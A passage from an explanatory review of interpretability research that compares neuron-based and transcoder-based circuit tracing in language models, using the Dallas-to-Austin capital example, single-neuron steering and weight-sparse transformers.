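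These results seem to conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who found that neurons performed much worse than transcoder features. But their study discarded all neurons whose activation fell below a threshold. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison is unfair, since nobody had simply replaced the transcoder with neurons and traced the circuit in the same way. The objection is a good one because, as the work on contributions showed, a unit's activation can be a poor guide to how much it affects the output.

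### Twenty-three neurons for Dallas

Arora and colleagues then asked the chat version of the model 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, their method found 257 neurons with high scores. They picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

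The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Finding the same groups in a different model, without a transcoder, makes it less likely that the method created the step through Texas. But the researchers knew the six groups in advance and chose the neurons by hand, which partly explains the close match.

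Arora and colleagues also tested one neuron on all 50 questions. This neuron, in layer 23, had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and its automatic description is roughly "the word 'is' when referring to state capitals". By multiplying its activation by factors between 0 and 2, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. The model would then answer "Texas" instead of "Austin", as one would expect if it had identified the state but not gone on to the capital.

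This is an impressive effect for a single neuron, but success on a majority of 50 questions could still mean many failures. As the editing experiments showed, controlling an answer through one part of a network does not prove that this part alone is responsible for it.

The researchers first traced which neurons affected the answer and then consulted the descriptions, rather than searching for a neuron labeled "capital" and assuming that the model used it. This order matters for the dispute over labels because some of the descriptions would have been poor guides on their own. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds primarily to Houston, and the description of one in the "say Austin" group refers to words ending in "un". Someone who searched the descriptions for "Dallas" or "Austin" would probably have missed both.

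### Training a network with few connections

Although 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement, the connections between neurons were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest links, but they needed about 100,000 links to reach a faithfulness of over 80 percent. That is too many for anyone to read one by one, and they acknowledge that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily.

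Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, address this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then prune the network to find the circuit for a simple task. One task is to close quoted text in a computer program with the right kind of quotation mark. In that circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks in general, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head later uses the general detector to find the opening mark and copies its type from the other neuron.

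In these circuits, the labels and connections together come close to a full explanation, and the parts are ordinary neurons. This shows that a neuron can be a good unit of explanation when it has few enough connections for a person to follow. But at a given size, networks with sparser weights perform worse, and Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits also come from specially trained networks, so they do not show how Haiku or Llama works.

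### Whether the units are at fault

The evidence from language models suggests that the problem is labelling units without tracing the connections between them, more than using units at all. Circuits built from neurons were as compact as those built from autoencoder features, and they reproduced the main steps of the Dallas example. Replacing neurons with purpose-built features did not solve the labelling problem, since Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled the look-up feature for 6 and 9. In another test, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, although the label "say 'during'" would fit many features.

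Examining connections can correct some of these mistakes. A neuron described as "Houston" seems irrelevant to a question about Dallas, but its effect on the answer shows that it belongs in the circuit. This error may have nothing to do with depth, however. The neuron may respond to several Texan cities, in which case the description is too narrow.

Superposition also remains a problem for single units. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons for the Dallas question, but only 23 of them (9 percent) have clear roles. The others also had high scores, so an explanation that covers only those 23 leaves out most of the circuit.
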